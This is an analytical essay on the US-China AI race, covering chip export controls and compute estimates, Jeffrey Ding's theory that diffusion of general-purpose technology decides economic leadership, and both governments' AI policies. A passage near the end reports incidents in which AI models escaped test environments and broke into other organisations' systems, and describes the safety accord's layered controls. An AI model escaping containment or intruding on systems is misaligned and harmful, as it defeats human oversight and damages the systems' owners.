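If the race depends on how much compute a single project has, an embargo that lets some chips through may achieve very little. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took over 450,000 advanced chips to China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the best AI supercomputers of early 2026. A national project might need no more than that.

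The controls can still make a large cluster harder to build by keeping the best chips out of China. Heim calculates that matching 100,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips might take 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C, which would need more power and much more complicated engineering. This handicap grows as training runs get bigger, but it would mostly disappear if Washington allowed China to buy better chips. The Institute for Progress estimated that a cluster of Nvidia's B30A, a chip that President Trump declined to offer China in trade talks, would cost only about 20 percent more than an equally powerful cluster of Nvidia's flagship B300.

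If total computing power is the prize, a leak in export controls matters in proportion to its size, and the controls can succeed even if China has a model as good as any American one. In the largest leak Heim describes, which involved no smuggling, TSMC made about three million chip dies for a company that was secretly buying for Huawei. This gave China the equivalent of about a million H100s.

Legal sales could be larger still. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that three million H200 chips would give China more compute than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 has the same processor as an H100, so three million of them would roughly double ChinaTalk's estimate of China's total compute. While chips are scarce, each one that goes to China also leaves one fewer for everyone else. If China's share of compute rose from 12 to 24 percent and the American share fell by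 the same 12 points, the American lead would shrink from 6.4 to one to 2.7 to one. The United States would then have to use 37 percent of its compute productively, up from 16 percent, to match a China that used all of its own.

Beijing has been limiting its own supply too. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because China had not approved large-scale imports. They would add about a fifth to ChinaTalk's total. China had earlier urged companies to buy domestic chips, so it seems willing to give up some compute now to build an industry that can supply it later.

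Until recently, Chinese companies could get around the controls by renting chips in other countries, which American rules generally allowed, according to Epoch's smuggling study. In November 2026, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Washington and the American laboratories acted at the same time against smuggling, offshore rental and distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs). By ChinaTalk's numbers, rented chips were 36 percent of China's compute, so ending those rentals could matter more than stopping new smuggling.

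Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind as a result. If they do, it will be hard to separate the effect of losing compute from the effect of losing access to American models' outputs. It is unclear whether the restrictions will last. Rhodium Group, in *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, considers both strict enforcement and a return to deal-making with Beijing, and expects something in between.

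### Whether more chips mean more power

Critics of chip counts point out that clever engineering can make up for having fewer chips. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said at the January conference where Lin also spoke that Chinese researchers were experts at getting the most out of few chips. In the formula above, this skill raises the work done per unit of compute. If China got 6.4 times as much work from each unit as the United States, it would cancel the American lead in Heim's chart.

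An advantage that large would be hard to keep. American companies can read Chinese papers and download Chinese models, and a method that both countries use leaves the ratio between them unchanged. Huawei's software is also much less mature than Nvidia's, so its chips probably perform worse in practice than their specifications suggest.

Efficiency weakens the total-compute argument more if countries run out of useful work for AI. The cost of a given capability has been falling quickly, so a fixed set of tasks needs fewer chips each year. If an economy can use only so many AI workers, because its firms and hospitals change slowly, a country with fewer chips will still reach that number, but later. If China's stock of chips grew 2.5-fold a year, the rate at which world chip sales have been growing, it would equal America's present total in about two years, even without better methods. Heim's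 argument therefore depends on demand for AI work continuing to grow about as fast as the supply of chips.

The standard unit, the H100-equivalent, is also a problem because it measures arithmetic, while running a model for users often depends more on how fast a chip can move data in and out of memory. China bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20 chips, which were designed to comply with the 2023 export rules. ChinaTalk counts them as only 224,000 H100-equivalents, while acknowledging that an H20 may serve users better than an H100. Counting each H20 as one H100 would raise China's total from 2.8 million to 4.1 million.

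American chips would need the same correction, and newer ones may gain a great deal from it. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew much faster than its arithmetic capacity, which grew 2.6-fold. The correction could therefore raise or lower the ratio. It matters most to Heim's argument, because AI workers spend their time running rather than training.

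Chips can also sit idle, in which case a national total is a poor measure of what a country is doing with AI. But China's leading developers, at least, seem to have little compute to spare. Lin said that meeting daily demand already took up the vast majority of Alibaba's compute and left little for research into the next generation of models, while OpenAI and others were devoting large amounts of compute to that research.

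## The case that wide use decides which nations rise

Alibaba keeps its chips busy answering customers, but this makes a country richer only if the customers do something useful with the answers. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding argues that a country becomes the leading economy by spreading a general-purpose technology through its industries better than its rivals do, whether or not it invented the technology.

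Ding's book has drawn attention from Microsoft and from Rishi Sunak, the former British prime minister, according to Good Authority's *Who will win the AI race?* (2025). In *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2025), a roundtable in the journal Asia Policy to which Ding replied, Drezner, Wei and colleagues largely accept that scholars have paid too much attention to invention. They are less sure how much Ding's theory explains, or whether a government could use it.

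Ding asks how, if technology drove Britain's rise, the inventions of the Industrial Revolution made its economy more productive than those of France and the Netherlands. The question is narrower than his title suggests. In *How Embracing New Technologies Defines Great Powers* (2025), a podcast interview for the Brussels think tank ECIPE, he said he was not trying to explain everything that made Britain powerful. Productivity is how much an economy produces from the resources it uses. The broadest measure, total factor productivity, counts labour and capital together, so a country doesn't look more productive just because it has bought more machines.

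### Leading sectors and general-purpose technologies

Ding argues against leading-sector theory, the view that a nation rises by dominating innovation in a few new, fast-growing industries. He told The Wire China that people who hold this view treat a national economy almost like a firm with a new product. The country that brings out the first smartphone, for example, can sell it around the world at monopoly prices until other countries make their own. It invests the extra profits at home, and its productivity keeps growing.

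Ding disagrees with this account about when the gains arrive, where the advantage lies, how many industries share the growth and which institutions a country needs.

A leading industry should help a country almost at once, because the country's exports boom while it has few competitors. A general-purpose technology takes much longer, because every industry that adopts it has to invent things to go with it and reorganise its work. This is why factories took so long to gain much from electricity. A steam-powered factory had one big engine that turned all the machines through shafts and belts. Early electric factories kept much of this arrangement, with several motors that each drove a group of machines. Engineers later gave every machine its own motor, which meant rethinking the layout of the whole factory. Ding puts the delay between the dynamo and large gains in American productivity at about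 four decades. He dates the current wave of AI to 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet beat older methods at recognising images, and he doesn't expect a huge effect on productivity before 2030, even in the country that adopts AI earliest.

Leading-sector theorists look for the country with the best firms, universities and inventors, and worry that its secrets will leak. Ding expects the secrets to leak. *Tomorrow's Electricity* (Wellisz, 2024), a review for the International Monetary Fund's magazine, summarises his argument that no country can keep a general-purpose technology to itself. The major economies can all get it eventually, and they differ mainly in how widely they use it.

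Ding cites a 2015 study by Andrews, Criscuolo and Gal that suggests diffusion matters more now, even though a firm anywhere can read about a new method on the day it appears. New methods were crossing borders faster than before, but inside each country the gap between the leading firms and everyone else had grown.

Ding also expects a general-purpose technology to raise productivity in many industries, whereas leading-sector theorists expect the growth to come from one or two. Simple arithmetic explains why breadth can matter so much. As an approximation:

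rise in national productivity ≈ sum of (each industry's share of the economy × its own rise in productivity)

If a new industry makes up 2 percent of the economy and becomes 50 percent more productive, national productivity rises by 1 percent. A technology that makes half of the economy 10 percent more productive raises it by 5 percent. Leading-sector theorists can reply that the new industry may grow until it is the biggest in the country, or that its know-how will spill over into other industries. Theorists who give the second reply concede quite a lot to Ding, since a spillover into other industries is diffusion.

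If spreading a technology matters more than inventing it, a country should change whom it trains. Leading-sector theorists want more star scientists, while Ding wants better skill infrastructure, his term for the schools, training and professional bodies that widen the pool of people able to apply a general-purpose technology. These institutions also standardise what engineers know, which helps them carry methods from one industry to another.

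Ding gives the example of Yuan Wenkai, who graduated from an ordinary vocational school in Guangdong and became an automation expert at a logistics company controlled by Alibaba. A country needs many people like Yuan if its warehouses are to make much use of existing AI, even if he is unlikely to invent a new kind. Ding accepts that richer countries also adopt technology faster, that common technical standards help it spread, and that a few dominant firms can slow it down by weakening competition. He concentrates on skills partly because people are involved in all of these other factors.

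### Dyes and machine tools, 1870 to 1914

Between 1870 and 1914, Britain declined relative to Germany and the United States. The United States overtook Britain in total factor productivity, but Germany never did, even though it led in chemicals, the most scientifically advanced industry of the time. By Ding's figures, German firms made more than 85 percent of the world's dyestuffs. Some of the best American chemists went to German universities for their doctorates.

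Ding traces the American rise mainly to machine tools, which cut and shape the parts of other machines. More precise tools let factories make nearly identical copies of a part, so the owner of a broken rifle could buy just the failed part instead of a new rifle. This method, which became known as the American system of manufacturing, changed industries from sewing machines to bicycles.

American firms were keener than European ones to use machines, though American machines were not necessarily better. Ding reports that the number of potential machine-tool users in the United States grew from 95,000 in 1850 to almost 1.5 million in 1910. The population roughly quadrupled in that time, so there were about four times as many potential users per head. This is evidence that the skills spread widely. But some potential users may never have used a machine tool, and growth in one country alone can't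 show that it outpaced its rivals.

Ding does compare countries on electric trams, and in 1900 the United States had ten times the mileage of the next country. Britain, France and Germany each had about half its population or more, so size explains only part of the difference. American cities were clearly quick to take up electricity. But Wellisz dates the electrical generator to 1871, and a lag of four decades would put the large productivity gains in factories around 1911, at the very end of the period. Electricity probably came too late to explain much of how America overtook Britain, so Ding's argument depends mainly on machine tools.

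The United States gained from chemistry through chemical engineering rather than by dominating the dye trade. MIT and other American schools made the field a separate discipline and taught general processes, such as crystallisation, that are useful whatever the product. These processes spread to petroleum, food preservation and many other industries. Because American chemists had learned so much of the science in Germany, this is Ding's clearest example of one country making the discoveries and another benefiting more from them.

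### Britain, Japan and the wider comparison

Britain's rise between 1760 and 1840 is harder to use against leading-sector theory, because Britain dominated cotton textiles, the leading sector of the day. Cotton production surged after the invention of the spinning jenny and the water frame. According to Wellisz, Ding answers that textiles accounted for only a small part of the later increases in productivity, industrial production and income per head. Ding gives a larger role to cheap iron, which many industries used to mechanise.

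Ding thinks Britain owed its advantage more to its large number of competent mechanics than to a few famous inventors such as James Watt. Many of these mechanics learned applied mechanics outside universities, at evening lectures and in mechanics' institutes. Britain's plentiful coal is a familiar alternative explanation. Ding replies that the Netherlands could also get cheap coal by the time iron machinery was spreading through the British economy, yet it made less use of the machinery.

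Japan did what leading-sector theorists recommend and still failed to take the lead. From the 1960s, Japanese firms won commanding shares of the markets for consumer electronics and important semiconductor components. Many Americans expected Japan's economy to overtake their own, but its growth stalled in the 1990s. Ding's explanation, as Drezner and colleagues recount it, is that computers spread more widely and quickly through the American economy, while Japan did not computerise its service industries deeply enough. Japan also trained and attracted far fewer software engineers.

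Japan's strengths were easier to see than its weaknesses. People noticed the Japanese televisions in American shops, but a small Osaka firm that still kept its accounts on paper would not make the news.

Ding also compares a larger group of nations to check whether countries with a better skill infrastructure for software engineering made more use of computers. This tests the link between skills and diffusion, but we can't learn much from it about the link between diffusion and economic leadership, because most countries in such a sample were never candidates to lead the world economy. Any such comparison also has to separate skills from wealth, since a rich country can afford both more engineers and more computers.

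### The reviewers' objections

Drezner, a professor of international politics, objects that Ding's theory is useful only in retrospect. A government can't follow the advice to spread the era's general-purpose technology if it doesn't know which technology that is. If green energy turns out to have more uses than AI, a country that trained a generation of AI engineers may have trained them in the wrong field.

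Ding concedes that nobody can forecast this precisely, but he thinks there are early signs. Sergio Petralia, for example, finds the patents that use a technology's vocabulary and counts how many classes of technology they cover. Other researchers count how many industries advertise for people with knowledge of a field. Ding says AI looks more general than biotechnology or blockchain on measures like these.

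That answer works fairly well for AI but less well for the historical cases, because Ding already knew who had won when he picked out the decisive technologies. He also had some freedom in how to classify them. Drezner lists electricity among the leading sectors of older theories, whereas Ding treats it as a general-purpose technology. Chemistry counts as a leading sector in German dye-making but as something much more general when taught as chemical engineering in America. A sceptic might suspect that Ding treats whatever technology the winner used most as the decisive one. Researchers could test this by classifying technologies using only patents and job advertisements from the time.

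Drezner's other complaint is that the theory leaves out politics. If the gains take decades, a government that pays for training today mostly benefits its distant successors. A country may also lose the contest long before its leaders notice, and by then even an excellent grand strategy won't save it. Drezner adds that new technology creates winners and losers at home, and that Ding says little about the conflict between them.

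Ding replies that governments do sometimes invest for the long term. His example is the workforce programmes in the CHIPS and Science Act, an American law best known for subsidising chip factories, if Washington carries them out in full. He also thinks scholars can help by telling leaders what to avoid. In his view the United States is better placed to spread AI than China, which is much better at producing innovations than at spreading them, a gap he calls a diffusion deficit. He considers it self-destructive for Washington to shut out Chinese students who would add to America's supply of AI engineers.

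Broad technical training benefits many people a little, so it has fewer determined supporters than aid for one leading industry, which benefits a small group with every reason to lobby for it. Ding does not yet have a theory of these politics, but he wonders whether countries with decentralised science and technology systems handle the problem better, because they can respond more quickly when employers need new skills. He leaves that question to other researchers, and leaves politicians to persuade voters.

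Wei and Solingen want to know which institutions work. Unless Ding specifies them in advance, any country that spread a technology successfully will turn out to have had good skill infrastructure, and the explanation becomes circular. Ding admits that he doesn't specify them. The institutions have included night lectures, engineering schools and computer science degrees, and he argues that only their function has stayed the same: they broaden engineering knowledge and make it more systematic. This is reasonable as history, but an education minister couldn't use it to decide whether to spend the next billion on universities, apprenticeships or company certificates. In the ECIPE interview, Ding said that how much AI training will happen outside universities is an open question.

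Wei and Solingen also point out that governments sometimes block diffusion on purpose, citing the effort by the Trump administration and Congress to hold back renewable energy. A country's access to a technology may also depend on foreign suppliers and platforms, as China's access to advanced chips does now. Ding's theory is mainly about domestic institutions, so it does little to account for a rival that can cut off the supply.

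They also ask whether AI differs from earlier technologies because it can replace workers and drive its own spread. Ding's reply does not address this question, although it matters to his theory, in which a shortage of trained people holds a technology back. That shortage would matter less if AI could do the work of the engineers who install it.

The historian Victor Seow asks who decides that a technology has spread successfully. A system that looks impressive in national statistics may work badly in practice, and governments tend to overstate their achievements. Ding has a similar worry about present-day figures. He told ECIPE that one employee playing around with ChatGPT doesn't mean a company has meaningfully adopted AI, and he dismissed some Chinese hospitals' announcements that they had integrated DeepSeek as publicity stunts. For his theory to make predictions about AI, someone will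 have to measure the difference between such superficial adoption and the reorganisation that made electric factories productive.

Kang thinks population explains Japan's failure better than computers do. By his count, Japan had about a third as many people as the United States, so it would have needed three times the American income per head to match the American economy. He puts the American population in the 1990s at 350 million, which is too high; the 1990 census counted 249 million, about twice Japan's population. With the census figure, Japan would still have needed twice the American income per head, while China, with four times as many people as the United States, needs only a quarter of it.

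Ding answers that population size is a poor guide to power, because a populous country also has to spend a lot on welfare and domestic security. He prefers a measure from the political scientist Michael Beckley that multiplies GDP by GDP per head. In the early 1990s, Japan's GDP reached 71 percent of America's and its GDP per head about 85 percent, which gives Japan 60 percent of the American score. China's GDP is now around 65 percent of America's and its GDP per head roughly 16 percent, which gives China 11 percent.

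However, Ding's two figures for Japan can't be in the same prices. A country with half America's population and 85 percent of its income per head has only about 43 percent of its GDP, which would lower Japan's score to 36 percent. China's score would be several times higher at purchasing-power prices, which make its economy larger than America's. Ding is right that Japan was a serious challenger, but he can't safely conclude from these numbers that China is a much weaker one.

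Kang also argues that China may succeed where Japan failed, citing the book's own figure that gains in total factor productivity produced 78 percent of Chinese growth between 1978 and 2007. If productivity decides which nations rise, China has been doing well. Ding replies that China's productivity is still far below America's. Both can be right, because a country that starts far behind has more to copy and can therefore improve faster.

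Ding doesn't address Kang's remaining explanation for Japan, which is that its people and politicians became comfortable and avoided economic reform. Japan's economy grew by less than 1 percent a year between 1990 and 2019. At 3 percent, it would have reached about $11 trillion instead of $6.2 trillion. Slow computerisation might have been one result of the reluctance to reform rather than the underlying problem. The collapse of Japanese share and property prices in the early 1990s also did lasting damage. Japan's experience is therefore good evidence that dominating electronics was not enough, but weaker evidence that wider use of computers would have been enough.

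### How much three cases can prove

The outcomes of the three contests are easy to compare:

| Period | Led the new industries | Did most to spread a general-purpose technology | Led in productivity at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1840 | Britain (cotton textiles) | Britain (iron machinery) | Britain |
| 1870–1914 | Germany (chemicals) | United States (machine tools) | United States |
| 1960–2000 | Japan (consumer electronics) | United States (computers) | United States |

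Britain's success fits both theories. Germany and Japan are clear counterexamples to leading-sector theory, and Ding needs only these two to show that dominating a glamorous new industry doesn't guarantee economic leadership. American success before 1914 also suggests that such dominance isn't necessary.

His positive claim needs more support. Ding told ECIPE that the country that came out ahead was always the one that led in diffusion, but he is describing only three contests, and the United States won two of them. The United States had abundant resources, a huge single market and, by the time of the Japanese challenge, an existing lead in productivity. Any of these could have helped it both to spread technology and to grow. In each case Ding also considers whether foreign threats or different varieties of capitalism explain the result better. Ruling those out is worthwhile, but three cases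 are too few to rule out every other explanation.

Causation could also run the other way, since Ding says that richer countries adopt technology faster. But the two older cases show that wealth can't be the whole explanation for who adopted most. The Dutch were richer than the British for most of the eighteenth century, and Britain was richer than the United States in 1870, yet in both contests the richer country adopted less and lost its lead. The Japanese case supports Ding less, because the richer country adopted more and kept its lead.

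In the historical cases, inventing a technology and spreading it are rarely as separate as they are in the theory. American firms did much of the pioneering work on interchangeable parts and computers, so the United States was a leading innovator in the technologies it spread best. Chemical engineering is a better example of a country borrowing science and then using it widely, but it is only part of one case. Ding's history gives a government good reason to spend more on diffusion, but much less reason to think it could safely stop inventing.

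### Growth and military power

Ding chose to study productivity because he thinks other kinds of power follow from it. He told ChinaTalk that economic power was the "most fungible" kind, meaning a country can convert it into the others. Like the historian Paul Kennedy, he thinks a country typically becomes the leading economy first and then turns its wealth into military and political strength. He believes the United States did this in the two world wars.

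However, the theory is meant to explain long-run economic growth, and it is a much less reliable guide to military power. Germany was a formidable enemy in both world wars, although it had not passed Britain in productivity before the first. Its chemical industry was part of the reason. When the British blockade cut off the Chilean nitrates that Germany needed for explosives, firms that had grown rich on dyes helped to replace them with synthetic ammonia. An industry that had done fairly little for national productivity thus kept the army supplied with shells. Germany still lost the first war to an alliance with greater economic resources, as Ding's theory would suggest, but only after four years of fighting.

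Ding acknowledges that governments may have goals besides productivity. He thinks Europe could do well from AI without its own technology giants, as long as it cares only about productivity. If it also worries about relying on American suppliers, it has to weigh growth against independence. Similarly, he accepts that a country might not want to depend on one source of energy, even though he doubts that natural resources decide which economies lead in the long run.

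The length of the contest also matters, because Ding's theory applies when rivals have decades to adopt the same technology. Someone who expects superintelligence to give its owner a decisive strategic advantage within a year or two could accept everything he writes about dyes and machine tools and still want to reach the frontier first.

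## What Washington and Beijing are pursuing

The American and Chinese governments both want AI to be widely used at home and abroad, and both want their own companies at or near the frontier. Commentators often say that America is racing to build superintelligence while China is racing to put AI to use. That is partly true of companies, since American laboratories talk about general intelligence far more than most Chinese ones do, but it describes the governments less well.

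### What Beijing counts

China's main policy on the use of AI is called AI Plus. It comes from the country's cabinet, in the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), and covers science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The State Council wants the "penetration rate" of new smart devices and AI agents to pass 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. (An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks with little supervision.)

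These targets are easier to meet than they sound. The smart devices that the State Council wants to promote include connected cars, AI phones and computers, robots, home appliances and wearables. Somebody who replaces a phone in 2028 will probably get one with AI whether they want it or not, so ordinary shopping could take China a good part of the way to 90 percent. The target also doesn't specify whether the 90 percent is a share of people, firms or devices, and each would give a different result. The Star's *China’s five-year plan emphasises ‘orderly’ AI development amid global tech volatility* (2026) describes the goal as AI in 90 percent of China's economy, which would be a far greater achievement.

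A separate manufacturing policy comes closer to what Ding would want to measure. Under the *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, which CSET has translated into English, officials are to select 1,000 benchmark enterprises and aim to have factories make deep use of three to five general-purpose models. But 1,000 firms are a tiny part of Chinese industry, and they will probably be firms that were already good at adopting technology.

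The 15th Five-Year Plan, which China's legislature adopted in March 2026, has 20 headline indicators for the years to 2030, none of which measures the use of AI. The closest, in EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, is the core digital industries' share of GDP, which planners expect to rise from 10.5 to 12.5 percent. This mostly measures companies that sell technology, so a steelworks that used AI well would not directly raise it. The figure is also not binding, unlike the plan's targets for grain and forests.

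Readers have formed opposite impressions of the plan. In DigiChina's specialist forum *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute counted 52 mentions of AI, up from six in the previous plan. Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) called the plan's tone "remarkably subdued". Both descriptions are fair, because planners called for AI in almost every part of the economy but set very few numerical targets.

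China's emphasis on use is partly a response to its difficulty in getting new technology adopted. Ben Murphy, who manages translations at CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, points out in the same forum that more of China's research breakthroughs come from state universities and institutes than America's do. The people who make discoveries often have little connection to the companies that could sell them. This is part of what Ding calls China's diffusion deficit, which planners have worried about for years.

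### General intelligence in China

China's 15th Five-Year Plan includes "actively exploring pathways towards general AI" in a list of technologies to encourage, after agents and robots. According to Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026), no consequential national policy document had mentioned artificial general intelligence (AGI) before.

Observers disagree about how much to read into these words. Johanna Costigan, who co-edited the DigiChina forum, thinks Beijing regards AGI as worth exploring but won't stake the country's future on it. Costigan notes that the government's 2026 work report, which sets priorities for a single year, left AGI out, and also argues that the Chinese term means "general-purpose" AI, referring to the range of uses rather than to human-like intelligence. That second argument is weak, because Xinhua, China's state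 news agency, translated the phrase as "artificial general intelligence" in *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026). The omission from the work report is better evidence that Beijing is in no great hurry.

Costigan says this phrase is the closest the plan comes to AGI, but in a box on brain science, planners also promise to "build a brain-inspired general intelligence system". The promise is one line among dozens of national science projects, including a deep-sea station and a moon base, and imitating the brain is a different route from training ever larger language models. Still, "build" is a stronger word than "explore". Elsewhere, planners ask for feasibility studies of ultra-large computing clusters, which a laboratory would need to train a frontier model but could also use to serve customers.

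Some Chinese laboratories are much more direct about wanting AGI. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has said publicly that he hopes to create it. Brookings names Liang and Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, as exceptions in an industry that discusses AGI less than its American counterpart. DeepSeek and Alibaba make some of China's best and most widely used models, and if any Chinese company builds AGI, it could easily be one of these two. The goals of a few leading laboratories are therefore a better guide to whether China will compete at the frontier than the goals of the average Chinese AI company.

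Much of the supposed contrast between the countries comes from comparing American executives with Chinese officials. Sam Altman of OpenAI called AGI "a near-term thing" in February 2026, and a month earlier Amodei predicted something equivalent within 12 to 24 months. Costigan observes that such remarks drive the American debate, while in China companies follow signals from officials. The two countries look more alike if we compare Altman with Liang, or the White House with the State Council.

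### Choice or shortage of chips

Brookings thinks China is concentrating on the use of AI both because it lacks the chips to do anything else and because it wants to, as the government steers companies towards adoption and robotics.

Chinese planners are responding to the shortage. In the DigiChina forum, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium describes how they hope to get more out of existing chips. A national network would send work to data centres with spare capacity, Beijing would restrain local governments that build data centres nobody needs, and more companies would move from their own scattered machines to large cloud providers. Schaefer cites a state-backed think tank's estimate that China's rate of cloud use is about 28 percent, against roughly 60 percent in the United States.

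But a shortage of chips doesn't by itself push a country from the frontier towards wide use, because use needs chips too. A laboratory that cared only about the frontier would turn customers away and give their chip time to its researchers. Alibaba has been doing nearly the opposite, with daily demand taking up most of its compute. (It also needs the customers' money, so this doesn't prove that it prefers them to research.)

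The chip shortage helps explain why Chinese companies publish their models' weights, even if it doesn't explain why Beijing wants AI everywhere. A company that sells access to a model has to supply the chips for every request, but users who download the weights find their own chips. Charles Sun of Yale argues in the DigiChina forum that, with little compute, it is rational for DeepSeek to give away its model and compete on efficiency.

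Beijing had both ambitions before the American chip controls of 2022. In 2015, it launched "Internet Plus", a similar campaign to put the internet into every industry. In 2017, it announced that China should lead the world in AI by 2030.

Beijing has been reluctant to import Nvidia's H200 chips, even though they would have helped Chinese laboratories train better models and serve more users. It therefore seems to care more about not depending on American suppliers than about either of those goals. In *China's next five-year bet on AI*, Arcesati likewise identifies self-reliance and diffusion as the plan's two big bets.

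The best evidence of whether Chinese laboratories emphasize use by choice or by necessity would be how they respond when their supply of chips changes. If they got many more chips and used most of them for research and large training runs, the shortage had probably been keeping them from racing to the frontier. If they used them mainly to serve customers, the emphasis on use was probably a choice. The recent American restrictions on smuggling and offshore rental may show whether laboratories with less compute cut their research or their services first.

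Subsidies complicate the test. Sun reports that China's finance ministry has proposed a 20 percent price advantage for domestic products in government purchasing, and that some data centres with Chinese chips have had their power costs cut by up to half. If a laboratory builds whatever the state will pay for, its choices may reflect the subsidies more than its own ambitions. Whether companies keep publishing their model weights is also an unreliable sign. Alibaba might stop once it had enough chips to sell access to everyone, because selling access is more profitable.

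### What Washington counts

The American government now says it is racing for superintelligence, but the word has changed its meaning. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens by describing a race for "global dominance in artificial intelligence". The White House's current website, *President Trump's SI Strategy and Action Plan*, has almost the same sentence with "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

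On 29 September 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence" and gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). The new usage covers even routine tools, such as a chatbot that helps people renew their passports. On the same day, he unveiled America.gov, an AI-powered website for federal services.

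The policies themselves are mostly about things other than AGI. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* website lists 15 headings under the plan's first pillar, on innovation. Three are about adoption by the economy, the government and the armed forces. Others cover open weights, manufacturing and workers, and none names AGI as a goal. The White House's *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* page features three executive orders. One sets up the Genesis Mission, in which 15 federal agencies work with industry and universities to apply AI to science. Another speeds up permits for data centres, and the third promotes exports. None of them creates the Manhattan Project for AGI that Congress's advisory commission had recommended.

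The White House (2025) listed exports first among the key policies when it announced the Action Plan. It aims to sell allies the full stack as a package, from chips to models and technical standards. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, told an Axios event that the race is about getting most of the world to use this stack and that "the metric is market share" (Axios, *How the White House defines the AI race with China*, 2025).

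David Sacks has used the figure of 80 percent to mean at least three different things. One is the share of the world that uses the American stack. In the Washington Examiner's *White House AI czar says US must outcompete China in technology innovation*, it is American companies' share of the AI market in five years, and Sacks adds that if Huawei had 80 percent instead, "we did something very, very wrong". In remarks reported by MeriTalk, he said America would be winning if its technology made up 80 percent of global compute.

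America had already won by the last measure before Sacks set the target. Fortune (2026) reports that Nvidia has roughly 85 percent of the market for the relevant chips, and ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies had made less than 5 percent of the world's AI computing power. But America is behind in downloads of open models.

Krishnan suggested counting tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. Unlike Microsoft's count of users, this would give heavy users more weight. But it would also give extra weight to models that give longer answers, and outsiders can't count the tokens a company produces when it runs a downloaded Chinese model on its own servers. Axios called the measure aspirational.

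Market share is also a convenient goal for anyone who wants to sell more chips. Sacks was arguing against a rule from the last days of the Biden administration that would have limited how many advanced chips most countries could buy. He complained that the rule's supporters treated diffusion as "a dirty word", when it is "how technology companies win". An official who thought the first country to build AGI would dominate the others would worry more about where the chips ended up.

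Washington also cares about the frontier. In *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment, Munga (2026) argues that it still measures winning by who builds the most advanced model. Trump's talks with Xi in September and November 2026 concentrated on frontier AI, and a new federal Super Intelligence Force is supposed to keep America ahead in developing it. The government's policy of speeding up private companies' data centres and otherwise keeping out of the way could also reflect trust that those companies will reach AGI first. The published aims don't show whether officials would give up some market share to protect a lead at the frontier.

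The White House Accord on Super Intelligence fits this hands-off approach. Trump signed it with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia on the day of the renaming order. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it asks companies that train and deploy frontier models for four layers of control:

- Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and are meant to stop models from breaking into other systems.
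- An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
- An independent committee of the board oversees all of this.

The accord is voluntary and adds no regulations. Its signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and they accept that laws may make sense later. The four layers do not limit how capable a model may become or how fast a company may build it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves". Amodei called the accord "a start", while Sacks treated it as complete.

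The accord followed a series of incidents in which AI models had escaped test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said at the signing that "safety is how trust is earned". Washington wants to sell American AI to the world, so it has a commercial reason as well as a moral one to make that AI safe.

### The contest for users abroad

Beijing describes its aims abroad in very different language. The State Council calls AI an "international public good" and promises to help countries of the Global South build their own capabilities. It supports the United Nations as the main forum for governing AI. The Five-Year Plan adds a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization and a platform for countries in the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure programme.

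American officials reject global governance of AI and offer countries "sovereignty" instead. At a summit in India in February 2026, they promised allies "cutting-edge and sovereign AI technologies", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Chatham House describes the policy more bluntly in the title of *Trump’s AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025).

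Official statements therefore give little support to Osaji's judgement that Beijing takes use abroad more seriously than Washington does. Washington has a market-share goal and an export order, while Beijing has set no comparable figure. The judgement has more support from what developers are using.

According to Munga, Hugging Face hosts more than 150,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen. Google's models come second with 83,000 derivatives. A derivative is somewhat better evidence of use than a download, because someone has adapted the model and uploaded the result.

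Munga says open models attract African developers mainly because of cost and control. With a closed model, developers pay for each use, and the provider decides how far they can customise it. They can download an open model, adapt it to local languages and run it on their own machines without usage fees. In Uganda, developers built a multilingual model called Sunflower on Alibaba's Qwen 3, then turned to Gemma, Google's family of open models, for newer work. Gemma cost about the same to train as Qwen, but its smaller versions needed less compute to run and could work on a phone. They also handled speech, which matters where many people can't read well.

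Munga concludes that African developers are choosing Chinese products for what they offer, not because they are Chinese, and that better American products could win them back. The Ugandan example supports this, but a single case can't show how often developers switch. The Ugandan developers also changed models for new work, which is easier than replacing the model in a product that people already use.

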